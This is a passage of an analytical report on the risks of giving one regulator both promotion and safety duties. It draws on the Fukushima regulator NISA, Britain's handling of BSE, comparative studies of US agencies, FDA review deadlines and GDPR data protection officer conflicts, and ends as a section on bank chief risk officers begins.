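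The owners' choices mattered too. NISA regulated both Fukushima Daiichi and Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which the company had built nearly 15 metres above sea level. Onagawa was closer to the centre of the earthquake and was hit by a wave of about 13 metres, but its reactors shut down safely.

### The parliamentary inquiry

Several inquiries followed. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that Prime Minister Naoto Kan set up one under Yotaro Hatamura, an engineering professor, and asked it to be independent of the existing nuclear administration. Japan's parliament, the Diet, chartered the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, or NAIIC (2012), its first ever independent commission. It interviewed more than 1,100 people in about six months.

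NAIIC called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that the government, the regulators and TEPCO should have foreseen and prevented. It found that the three had colluded, that TEPCO had used its close relationship with regulators to weaken or delay new rules, and that the regulators' independence "was a mockery". The commission called this regulatory capture and blamed it on the regulators' lack of expertise.

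The commission thought that regulators had committed themselves so firmly to the idea that nuclear plants were safe that they were reluctant to write new rules, since a new rule would imply that existing plants were not safe enough. In its report, it described NISA's position inside METI as making this worse. A separate regulator could also have become reluctant for the same reason. But METI needed towns to accept reactors, so its officials had a stronger reason than most to keep insisting that nothing was wrong.

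People still disagree about whether better regulation would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. It reasoned that a sea wall based on the 2002 warning would not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was much larger and came from more directions. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that regulators could also have required watertight buildings. The ruling makes it harder to say how much damage NISA's failures caused, though it doesn't excuse NISA for ignoring the warnings.

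### The treaty rule that Japan formally met

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, made the idea behind the American split of 1974 an international rule. Article 8(2) requires each country to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation between the functions of the regulatory body" and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Japan had joined the convention and maintained that NISA met this rule.

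The claim had some basis, because the article separates functions and does not mention ministries. A country can therefore argue that two offices under one minister are enough. The article also has no rules on who appoints the regulator's head, who controls the regulator's budget, or where its staff work next. Countries report on their own compliance, and other members question them at review meetings but cannot penalise them.

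In 2007 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, reviewed NISA and judged it effectively independent of METI's energy agency, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. NISA was indeed a distinct organisation with its own duties, but its staff still depended on METI for their next posts, and its licensing powers came from METI's minister. In June 2011 the Japanese government told the IAEA that it would separate NISA from METI, in effect admitting that the earlier arrangement was inadequate.

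The Nuclear Safety Commission did not make up for this weakness. It could not refuse a licence, so it depended on the regulator to act on its advice, and it had accepted the utilities' arguments about blackouts. Japan formally had internal separation and an outside check, but neither gave anyone with independent expertise the power to overrule METI.

### The regulator created in 2012

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The Diet must approve the appointment of its five commissioners, who make decisions independently, although the authority is administratively part of the environment ministry. A "no-return rule" stops its staff from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Most of the original staff came from NISA and brought their old habits with them, as officials did at the American NRC.

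The NRA has been willing to hurt the industry. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and only 15 had restarted by the spring of 2026, the first at Sendai in August 2015. The NRA is not solely responsible for the low number, because owners chose to scrap some old reactors, and lawsuits and local opposition held up others. But in 2021 it barred TEPCO from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under the second reactor at Tsuruga.

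An IAEA team that visited in 2016 said the NRA had shown the independence and transparency that Japan lacked before the accident, but that it needed better inspections and more competent staff, according to Claims Journal (2016). Another team visited in early 2026 and confirmed that Japan had further strengthened its regulatory framework, according to *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Kaifu, 2026). These reviews deserve some weight, but the refusal at Tsuruga is better evidence, because the IAEA had approved of NISA too and its own statute requires it to expand the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

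METI has since regained one important power. After Fukushima, the nuclear safety law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years. A 2023 reform moved the limit to the electricity law, under METI, and let owners exclude from the count some of the time their reactors had spent shut down. METI treated the operating period as a question of "utilization policy" and said that no reactor could run unless the NRA confirmed it was safe.

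One argument for this division of labour is that an age limit is a crude measure of safety and the NRA still inspects old reactors. But the commissioners approved their side of the change by four votes to one, an unusual split for them. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, objected that neither new science nor safety concerns had prompted it. NRA officials had also met METI staff privately several times before the commissioners discussed the change in public.

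The NRA has also changed its mind about a deadline. Its rules require each plant to have a backup facility that can cool the reactor after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate plane crash. In 2019 the utilities asked for more time because construction was larger and harder than they had expected. The NRA refused, arguing that it could no longer make old plants meet new standards if deadlines kept slipping, according to Sakagami (2026). That source, *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間 電力会社救済・規制緩和に反対*, is a presentation for a citizens' group that opposes the NRA's later change of mind. Sendai's first reactor missed its deadline and had to shut down in March 2020.

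The utilities tried again in 2025 and had more success. Until now, the five-year period has started when a plant's construction plan is approved. Under the new rule, it starts when commercial operation begins. That moves the deadline for the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from September 2029 to April 2031, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body. The seventh reactor has already missed its deadline and gets no extension. The final text went to the commissioners on 26 August 2026, after 152 public comments, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *意見公募の結果及び規則の改正* (2026).

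The new rule is defensible, because under the old one a plant's five-year period kept running even while its reactor was idle. But it also gives the utilities much of what the NRA refused them in 2019, and it comes when politicians want more reactors. On the same day in August, a council chaired by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi adopted an energy package that calls for the maximum use of nuclear power, with safety as a precondition. The package looks ahead to replacing 11 to 14 reactors in the 2050s, according to *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (Ohno, 2026).

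Other proposals go further. In June a panel of the ruling party argued that the NRA should shift its focus from restoring public trust to being "efficient and effective", the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum reported. The business group Keizai Doyukai asked for more predictable reviews. In July the Japan Innovation Party proposed abolishing the 60-year limit. It also proposed easing the no-return rule for younger and mid-career staff, though not for senior officials, in the hope of broadening their experience. A shortage of expertise helped cause capture at NISA, so easing the rule deserves consideration, but junior officials have the most career ahead of them and may worry most about offending a future employer.

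Critics on the other side doubt the NRA's independence from the utilities, including the anti-nuclear group CNIC in its statement *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026). The NRA also still relies on the utilities' data. In September 2026 Chubu said it would withdraw its restart applications for two reactors at Hamaoka, after an independent committee found that its workers felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data submitted to the NRA, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). No arrangement of ministries would have prevented that, although a regulator with more experts of its own might catch it sooner.

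### How the agriculture ministry handled BSE

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) supported farmers and food companies and shared responsibility for food safety with the Department of Health. In November 1986, its veterinary laboratory identified BSE, a disease that destroys cattle's brains. BSE spread because farmers were feeding cattle meal made from the remains of other cattle.

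That December, a MAFF pathologist warned that the disease could have severe consequences for exports and possibly for people. During the first half of 1987, the ministry restricted what its vets could publish or tell colleagues outside government. MAFF did not bring in the government's chief medical officer until March 1988, more than a year after the discovery.

The ministry then took several measures that cost the industry money. In July 1988 it banned the use of cattle and sheep remains in cattle feed, after giving feed companies about five weeks to clear their stocks. It began slaughtering sick cattle that August, and in November 1989 it banned the riskiest offal, including brain and spinal cord, from human food. But until December 1995 processors could still use machines to strip meat from cattle backbones, which might have bits of spinal cord attached.

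Ministers kept saying that beef was safe. They relied on a scientific working party under Sir Richard Southwood, which had called the risk to people remote in 1989 but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that assessment was wrong. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten young people. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain. The Telegraph reported that by 2000 the government had destroyed 4.4 million cattle as a precaution and spent more than £5 billion.

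### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The new Labour government announced an inquiry in December 1997 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. It took almost three years, cost £27 million and filled 16 volumes, according to the London Review of Books' *The BSE Inquiry*. Its terms required it to judge officials by what people knew at the time, which made it less likely to condemn them than an inquiry free to use hindsight.

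The Phillips inquiry concluded that it was "not MAFF's policy to lean in favour of the agricultural producers" at consumers' expense (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 2000). It considered the government's measures sensible, but found that they sometimes came late and that officials did not always enforce them properly. When an MP later asked whether senior civil servants had pressured scientists to suppress data, the agriculture minister, Nick Brown, replied that Phillips had not found this (Hansard, 2001). Brown's party had been in opposition during the crisis, so he had no obvious reason to protect the ministers who were then in charge.

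The inquiry blamed several other things:

- Officials did not realise that a tiny amount of infected material could pass on the disease. Phillips considered this the biggest single factor in its spread, and it also made officials less strict about enforcing the rules.
- Feed companies deliberately flouted the feed ban, which infected thousands more cattle, as Driver, in *BSE*, reported.
- The government waited for expert committees when it could sometimes have decided faster itself. Just Food described the system for appointing them as long drawn out.
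- Officials designed rules without thinking hard enough about how slaughterhouses and feed mills would follow them.
- The government tried so hard to prevent alarm that it misled people about how certain the science was. The report described this as "an approach whose object was sedation".

The finding about producers concerns only policy, and officials can weigh evidence differently without any policy of doing so. MAFF's vets and administrators worked with farmers every day and had seen what a food scare could do to exports, so they may have found it easier than health officials would have to believe that beef was safe. By September 1994 research had changed the scientific assessment of the risk to people, but public statements did not reflect the change, even though some of those responsible for them knew about it, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*.

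Erik Millstone, a BSE policy specialist at Sussex University, was harsher. He told the New Statesman that MAFF had spent too little on BSE research, started too slowly, and avoided studies that might undermine its policies. MAFF funded £37.9 million of the more than £60 million that the government spent on research into BSE and related diseases between 1987 and 1996. This weakens his claim about money but does not show whether MAFF avoided particular questions. Phillips thought, though only with hindsight, that some research should have started earlier.

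The evidence of bias is therefore weaker in Britain than in Japan. MAFF banned profitable products because of a risk it believed was remote, whereas NISA ordered no action even though it had calculations of a serious risk.

### Why Britain created the Food Standards Agency

The government decided to take food safety away from MAFF without waiting for the Phillips inquiry's findings. Philip James, a nutrition scientist, recommended a separate agency in a 1997 report for Tony Blair, and a deadly outbreak of *E. coli* in Scotland had added to the pressure. Parliament passed the law in 1999, and the Food Standards Agency (FSA) opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. James and the government both argued that people no longer believed a ministry that spoke for farmers as well as consumers.

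An honest ministry can have this problem too, because people who can't check whether it is neutral have good reason to discount what it tells them. To use invented numbers, suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a food is dangerous, and that a neutral body would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it were dangerous. A neutral body's reassurance should lower their estimate of the danger to about 3%. If they think the ministry is equally likely to be neutral or to call the food safe 90% of the time whether or not it is, the same reassurance from the ministry should lower their estimate only to about 12%.

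A combined mandate can damage trust even if it never changes a decision, and clearing MAFF of bias could not repair the damage. The Health Foundation notes that the inquiry found people felt betrayed in 1996, although the government had not lied to them. People who lose trust may avoid safe food or ignore a true warning.

The new agency's main legal purpose was to protect public health and consumers' other interests in food. It had its own board, answered to Parliament through health ministers, and could publish its advice even if ministers disliked it. The right to publish may have helped its credibility as much as the move out of MAFF, since outsiders could check its reasoning. In 2003 the FSA recommended replacing the ban on eating cattle older than 30 months with a testing system. The government did so in 2005 with little public protest. It is hard to imagine so little protest if MAFF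 had proposed the change in 1996. But far fewer cattle had the disease by 2005, so the FSA was not the only reason for the muted response.

Not everyone trusted the separate agency. The New Statesman claimed in 2000 that MAFF had already undermined it. *Cheap food, poor policy* (Lang, 2000) argued that health had been neglected in the food chain and that public wellbeing should guide food policy as a whole. The government abolished MAFF in June 2001, during a foot-and-mouth epidemic, and moved responsibility for farming to Defra, a new department for the environment and rural affairs.

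### What ministers moved out of the agency

In 2010 a new coalition government reduced the FSA's role in England. It moved nutrition to the Department of Health and non-safety rules on labelling and food composition to Defra, so the department responsible for farming again had some say over what shoppers learned about their food. The FSA kept food safety, the part of its job that BSE had made most sensitive.

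The new division caused trouble when Irish inspectors found horsemeat in beef burgers in January 2013. The problem was mainly fraud, but nobody could be sure at first that the meat was safe. The FSA was responsible for checking that food matched its label, and Defra for labelling policy. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, found later that year that the 2010 changes had confused local authorities and food companies about who was in charge.

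## Comparisons across many regulators

Most of what people know about combined promotion and safety mandates comes from inquiries into disasters. Agencies that managed both duties without trouble leave much less of a record, because nobody holds public inquiries into them. Reading more inquiries does not fill this gap.

This can be badly misleading. For example, two countries could each have 100 regulators and five disasters over a decade, with four of the five disasters happening under a regulator with a combined mandate.

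| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with a combined mandate | 80 | 20 |
| Disasters among them | 4 (5%) | 4 (20%) |
| Regulators with only a safety duty | 20 | 80 |
| Disasters among them | 1 (5%) | 1 (1.25%) |

The five inquiry reports could be identical in country A, where combining the duties makes no difference, and in country B, where regulators with combined mandates have disasters at 16 times the rate of the others. The only way to tell the countries apart is to count the regulators that had no disaster.

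The United States may be closer to country A. Of the 49 federal agencies that Carrigan classed as regulators, 38 also had some other kind of programme. If disasters struck these agencies at random, more than three-quarters would hit one with combined duties, and critics could blame the combination each time.

### Scoring 144 agencies

Carrigan wanted to know whether the Federal Reserve, MMS and NISA were typical of regulators with several jobs or just easy to remember. To compare agencies that do very different work, he used the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Budget examiners worked with the agencies to grade each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which made up half of the overall grade and rated how far a programme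 had met its goals. From the scores of 1,062 programmes, he calculated an average between 0 and 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to larger programmes.

PART also put each programme into a category, such as grants, loans, research or regulation. Carrigan called an agency a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind. This group is much broader than agencies with combined mandates, because it includes regulators that also fund research, even if the research does nothing to help an industry grow.

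| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

Multiple-purpose regulators scored about 9 points lower than all the other agencies as a group. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points both when Carrigan adjusted for the agencies' budgets and political leanings and when he adjusted for budgets and compared agencies within the same government department. Closing the gap would raise the average multiple-purpose regulator's score by about 20%.

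Sam Batkins, who reviewed the later book for the Cato Institute, wrote that multiple-purpose regulators scored 32% lower than other regulators and 17% lower than agencies that do not regulate. The averages above suggest that he reversed the comparisons. Other regulators scored 32% higher than multiple-purpose regulators, which means multiple-purpose regulators scored 24% lower. They scored about 15% lower than agencies that do not regulate.

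Multiple-purpose regulators' regulatory programmes scored almost the same as their other programmes, 49.0 compared with 48.2. The regulatory programmes should have scored worse if the agencies were sacrificing safety to their other work. Carrigan takes the similar scores as evidence against the usual account of MMS and NISA, in which regulation lost out to the agency's other job.

That conclusion is too strong, because the score measures progress towards stated goals and would miss much of the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. For example, an agency could meet its target for the number of inspections while the inspections became less thorough.

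Carrigan also checked whether agencies do badly whenever they mix different kinds of work. Of the six other types of programme he tested, only services that federal employees provide directly were associated with clearly lower scores when agencies combined them with other work. Mixing research with other work made almost no difference. So adding other jobs to regulation seems particularly awkward.

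### Reasons to doubt the gap

The White House was grading its own agencies, and its politics affected the grades. Conservative-leaning agencies scored higher. A gap in leaning as large as that between the Department of Labor and the more conservative Department of the Interior corresponded to about 11 points, which is more than the whole effect of combining purposes. Carrigan adjusted for this, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the scores. He argues that grading mistakes matter only if examiners were systematically harsher on multiple-purpose regulators. He thinks this unlikely, because examiners graded one programme at a time and the same examiner may not have handled both an agency's regulatory programmes and its other ones.

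Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, a harder problem would remain, because Congress and presidents do not assign duties at random. They may give several jobs to one agency because the field is difficult to manage, as Interior did with offshore drilling. If agencies in such fields score low under any arrangement, the comparison makes combining duties look worse than it is. Comparing agencies within a department removes some of this problem, but a single department can contain both easy and hard fields.

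Carrigan considers the reverse possibility, that poor performance leads governments to change an agency's structure. Since governments tend to split up bad performers, the worst multiple-purpose regulators would drop out of that group, and the true gap would be larger than the one he measured. This argument is reasonable, but it does not account for governments that combine duties because a field is already in trouble.

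The regulation-only group has only 11 agencies. Structure, politics and budgets together account for 11% of the variation in scores, so other factors explain most of the differences between agencies. The scores also do not measure disasters, and Carrigan acknowledges that his results cannot show whether combined duties caused the financial crisis, the oil spill or the meltdown.

Following the same agencies over time would be more convincing, since researchers could see what happened when an agency gained or lost a duty. Carrigan could not do this because the budget office re-graded only some programmes each year. Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, now offers better data, with yearly performance estimates for 135 federal departments and agencies from 2002 to 2024. The estimates also cover the break-up of MMS.

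### Whether confused priorities explain it

Goal ambiguity is the usual explanation for why agencies with several jobs do badly, meaning that staff are unsure what their agency is trying to achieve or which goal comes first. They waste time working out what to do, argue over priorities, and lose motivation because they cannot see what their work contributes to.

To test this, Carrigan used government surveys from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 responses from federal employees. In one item, employees said whether they agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities." He measured the clarity of each agency's goals by the share of its staff who strongly agreed. That share averaged 31% and ranged from 20% to 67%.

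Two of Carrigan's results support the usual explanation, that multiple-purpose regulators perform worse because their goals are less clear. Agencies with clearer goals performed better. Where the share of staff who strongly agreed was 7 percentage points higher, the results score was about 4 points higher. Multiple-purpose regulators also had less clarity, with 29% of staff strongly agreeing, compared with 32% elsewhere. But when Carrigan included both clarity and structure in the same analysis, most of the performance gap remained.

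| Comparison | Gap in results score | Gap after allowing for goal clarity |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, adjusted for politics and budget | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Agencies in the same department, adjusted for budget | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Goal ambiguity therefore accounts for about a seventh of the gap in the first comparison and essentially none in the second. A single survey question is a crude measure, and a better one might explain more. Carrigan got similar results when he used the full range of answers and added questions about whether managers communicate goals.

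Clear goals are not necessarily good for safety either, because an agency can end its confusion by choosing one duty and neglecting the other. Carrigan describes how the US Forest Service, whose duties included both producing timber and protecting wildlife, put timber first and reinforced that choice through hiring, training and internal oversight. Most of its rangers may have understood their job clearly, but that clarity did little to protect wildlife.

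Carrigan attributes the rest of the gap to poor coordination. Some agencies keep their jobs apart to avoid confusion, and then the people doing them fail to share what they know. He drew this idea from the safety and royalty staff at MMS. He had no measure of coordination at the other agencies, so the explanation is still a guess for them.

Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), is closer to the question of promotion and safety. It found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Staff with both duties were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helped to explain the poor results. Carrigan gives the example of the Social Security Administration, whose staff saw themselves as advocates for the people they served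 until Congress also had them judge disability claims.

This finding is more relevant than the original 9-point gap because supporting and restraining the same target is close to what a combined mandate requires. It suggests that giving a nuclear regulator a research programme on reactor safety is much less risky than asking it to help reactor companies grow. But it is still a comparison between agencies whose duties governments chose, and "support" can include paying benefits as well as promoting an industry.

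### Why Carrigan would still combine some duties

Despite these results, Carrigan thinks that combining duties is sometimes better, a view he repeats in the book version, Carrigan (2017). His reasoning comes from a mathematical model, which he developed further in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). In the model, politicians want an agency to succeed at two jobs, and outside events make each job easier or harder from year to year. A combined agency can see these changes and move its people where they are needed.

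In a simplified version with invented numbers, a government has 12 staff for two jobs. Each job needs four people in an easy year and eight in a hard one, and half of all years are hard. If the government splits the staff into two agencies of six, both jobs succeed only when both have an easy year, which happens 25% of the time if the two jobs' hard years are unrelated. A combined agency can also cope when only one job has a hard year, by moving two people across, so it succeeds at both jobs 75% of the time. But if the two jobs always have their hard years together, either arrangement succeeds at both jobs half the time.

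The combined agency in Carrigan's model has a weakness too. It is unsure how much the politicians it answers to care about each job, so it hedges by dividing its effort more evenly than they would like. This hedging does more harm when the two jobs' hard years are unrelated than when they coincide, but the freedom to move staff between jobs is also worth more when they are unrelated. An agency whose goals look badly confused may therefore lose a lot if it is split.

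But the freedom to move resources is one of the risks to safety work. The AEC used that freedom to fund the breeder reactor with money from safety research. Carrigan's model would treat this as good management because politicians also wanted the breeder. A government that separates the duties may be trying to stop its successors from making the same choice. Carrigan's model also assumes that staff can switch jobs, but many lack the skills to do so, as an accountant would on an oil rig.

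### Drug reviewers with a deadline

Carrigan's comparisons group together many kinds of second job. Researchers can run a narrower test on drug approval in the United States by comparing decisions the same agency made close to a deadline with those it made further from it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new medicines. Since 1992 it has been able to charge companies substantial fees, and in return it agreed to decide faster. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that by 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and that company fees paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on drug reviews. These deadlines add a speed target to a safety reviewer's job.

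Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked whether each drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. One of the near-deadline drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

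The FDA disputed the data at once. It released its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but too few to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, its head of drugs, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse one, CTV News reported. The researchers rechecked their numbers and stood by them. That July, Carpenter admitted that they had missed four or five black box warnings. He said the FDA's records also lacked a number of them, and he published the raw data with a 151-page memo.

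| Share of drugs with serious safety problems | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| Revised figures, July 2008 | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The corrections reduced the gap from more than fourfold to threefold. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 troubled drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. A gap of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the numbers are small enough for a few disputed warnings to matter. If four of the 13 drugs did not belong on the list, the rates would be about 10% and 5%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve. The study is therefore good but not overwhelming evidence.

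The same pattern could appear without any rushing if difficult drugs take longer to review, making them more likely to reach the deadline, and also cause more trouble after approval. But difficult drugs should also be common among those approved after the deadline, and the comparison group, which includes those drugs, did better overall.

A follow-up paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), again found that FDA decisions clustered just before the deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems once they were on sale. The drugs themselves do not easily explain the clustering, since their risks do not depend on the FDA's calendar.

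Reviewers also seem to rush when no law sets a deadline. Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found that drug agencies in several countries approve more drugs at the end of the month and in December, and that those drugs have more harmful side effects. In a summary from the Cato Institute, they estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This estimate depends heavily on how many of the deaths a slower review would have prevented.

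This last finding complicates the case for separation. If reviewers rush to finish pending work before the holidays, then taking away an agency's promotion duty will not stop it from favouring work that is easy to count. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding back some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review, neither of which needs a new agency.

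The drug studies may also understate the effect of a promotion duty. An FDA reviewer with doubts can meet the deadline by refusing the drug, but an official with a target for the number of new reactors or new AI tools cannot meet it by refusing them. That official is under pressure to approve as well as to decide quickly. None of these studies tested a target of that kind.

They also do not show that the deadlines did more harm than good, because faster reviews also bring useful drugs to patients sooner. Cohen and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that even if an agency is too cautious, it makes no sense to relax its standards only for drugs that happen to come up at the end of the month.

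The FDA approved more than 300 drugs in the years Carpenter studied, but the NRC licenses so few reactors that a comparable sample would take decades to collect. With such a sample, researchers could run the same test on the NRC's new licensing deadlines, checking whether approvals bunch up just before them and whether reactors approved then need more safety fixes later.

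## Privacy officers, bank risk officers and NASA safety staff

Many organisations employ someone to check their colleagues' plans, and the checker often has the same boss as those colleagues. European privacy law tries to protect the checker by barring privacy officers from holding certain other jobs at the same time. Some banks have their chief risk officer report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators told it to give its technical checkers their own budget and the power to refuse approval.

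### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies and many companies that handle personal data on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The DPO advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the law, and deals with the privacy regulator. Article 38(3) forbids employers from telling DPOs how to do this work or punishing them for it, and requires DPOs to report directly to top management. Article 38(6) lets DPOs do other work as long as it does not "result in a conflict of interests".

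The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC chaired the works council, which represents staff, at the chipmaker X-FAB, where he worked. In 2015 X-FAB and its sister companies also made him their data protection officer. The privacy regulator in the German state of Thuringia objected, and the companies removed him in December 2017. He sued to keep the post and won in two German courts. X-FAB then appealed to the Federal Labour Court, which asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

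The Court of Justice held that a data protection officer (DPO) cannot have another job that involves "determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices independently. National courts must decide case by case whether a job does so, based on how the organisation works. The Court also let countries require a good reason for dismissing a DPO, unless that would protect a DPO whose other job makes independence impossible.

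FC then lost his case at the Bundesarbeitsgericht, Germany's Federal Labour Court. The court reasoned in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (2023) that a works council decides which staff data to demand from the employer and how to use them, so its chair, who represents it, cannot normally also be the DPO. The court did not decide whether an ordinary member of the council could be.

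A works council chair has no duty to promote the use of data, so the X-FAB test covers a wider problem than combined mandates. It stops people from reviewing their own decisions. Most officials with a promotion duty would fail it, because they usually help decide how to use the technology. But the test might miss someone who has a target for new projects and leaves the decisions about data to others. British guidance, as described by the law firm CMS, covers that case better because it warns against giving a DPO competing objectives that could make data protection secondary to business interests.

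A DPO also has less power than a safety duty requires. According to *In-house DPOs*, by Van Asbroeck, Boardman and Rezzouk-Hammachi, the Belgian regulator held in 2019 that a DPO should only advise on whether to delete a person's data and leave the decision to the organisation. This follows from the rule, since DPOs who made such decisions would have to review their own decisions. But it means that a company can listen to its DPO's objections and then carry on.

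### Which job combinations failed

The best-known case began when Proximus, Belgium's largest telecoms company, reported a data breach to the regulator, as the law required. The regulator's investigators noticed that the company's data protection officer (DPO) was also its director of audit, risk and compliance. In April 2020 the regulator fined Proximus €50,000 for this conflict of interest, but did not penalise it for the breach (Ronco, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020, *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO*).

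Proximus argued that the director's job was only advisory. The regulator replied that the director ran three departments and must therefore have decided why and how each used personal data. For example, an internal audit might involve reading employees' emails, and the director, as data protection officer (DPO), would then have to judge an investigation they had ordered. The regulator also worried about confidentiality, because people who complain to a DPO may not want the head of audit to know.

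CMS reports that the decision surprised many people because companies often put their DPO in the compliance department. Audit, risk and compliance are all checking jobs, and nobody had asked the director to increase the use of data. By the regulator's reasoning, almost any head of department would be unsuitable. However, someone junior enough to avoid the conflict may lack the standing to challenge senior managers.

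The fine was small, at about €13 for every €1 million of Proximus's turnover, and the legal maximum was nearly €78 million. The regulator accepted that Proximus had not meant to break the rule but considered the company seriously negligent. Proximus did not appeal and agreed to change the post.

The conflict in a Berlin case was more obvious. An online retailer's DPO was also managing director of two companies in the same group, which handled customer service and orders for the retailer. He therefore had to check whether companies he ran were using the retailer's data lawfully. The Berlin regulator warned the retailer in 2021, found the arrangement still in place the next year, and fined it €525,000, according to the regulator's press release, *Conflict of interest of company data protection officer* (2022). The retailer ended the conflict while the case was under way. The fine was almost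 three-quarters of the €716,575 in fines the regulator issued that year, DataGuidance reports.

Regulators have also fined companies for appointing their own leaders as data protection officer (DPO). Austria's regulator fined one company €5,000 because its managing director was its DPO. It objected that the post came with no set hours, separate budget or reporting line to the supervisory board (Zunic Law, *CEO as Data Protection Officer?*). Poland's regulator fined a company €2,700 for appointing its chairman (EDPB, *Polish SA*).

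A recent Spanish case shows that reporting to top management does not remove a DPO's conflict of interest. A provincial council had put its DPO in charge of its whistleblowing channel, which meant deciding how to handle the personal data in complaints. The DPO warned that the two jobs might be incompatible. The council asked the regulator, which agreed with her in February 2025, but the council left her in both posts until after formal proceedings had begun. The regulator rejected the idea that formal arrangements such as reporting to top management can make a DPO independent while the DPO is running the system under review, according to ECIJA's *Incompatibilities and conflict of interest between the DPD and the RSII* (2026). A reporting line can still matter. Norway fined the telecoms company Telenor four million kroner, about €350,000, partly because it had not set up a direct line from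 its DPO to top management. Telenor had abolished the post after receiving the regulator's advance notice (MLex's *Telenor faces Norwegian GDPR fine over privacy compliance failures* (2025)).

These cases are a few examples of a common problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, collected 17,490 survey responses for its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Respondents reported that DPOs had many extra tasks, some of which overlap with the work a DPO is supposed to check.

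| Extra task given to the DPO | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Handling people's requests about their data | 50.9% |
| Developing data protection processes | 45.2% |
| Drafting or negotiating contracts | 45.1% |
| Drafting or carrying out risk assessments of data use | 36.1% |
| Taking part in decisions on data use | 20.7% |
| Responsibility for whether data use is lawful | 20.4% |

Fewer than half of data protection officers (DPOs) worked full time in the typical country. In four countries, at least 30% of respondents said that the DPO was not expected to report to top management, although the law requires it. Very few respondents reported that a DPO had been dismissed or punished, but most of the answers came from employers, who had little reason to admit doing so. One regulator told the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that a DPO without a separate budget may hesitate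 to criticise an employer that could cut the DPO's funding.

The fines and the survey show which combinations regulators reject and how common those combinations are, but not whether people's data are safer when the DPO has no conflicting job. Finding out would require comparing breaches or complaints at similar organisations with and without a conflicted DPO. The Proximus case does not answer this question either, because the regulator did not trace the breach to the DPO's two jobs.

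### Risk officers at banks

Research on banks comes closer to measuring results. A bank's chief executive is supposed to both grow the bank and control its risks, which is similar to a combined mandate. The chief risk officer (CRO) is responsible only for risk. But if the CRO reports to the chief executive, a warning goes first to the person whose plans it might delay and who may also influence the CRO's pay.

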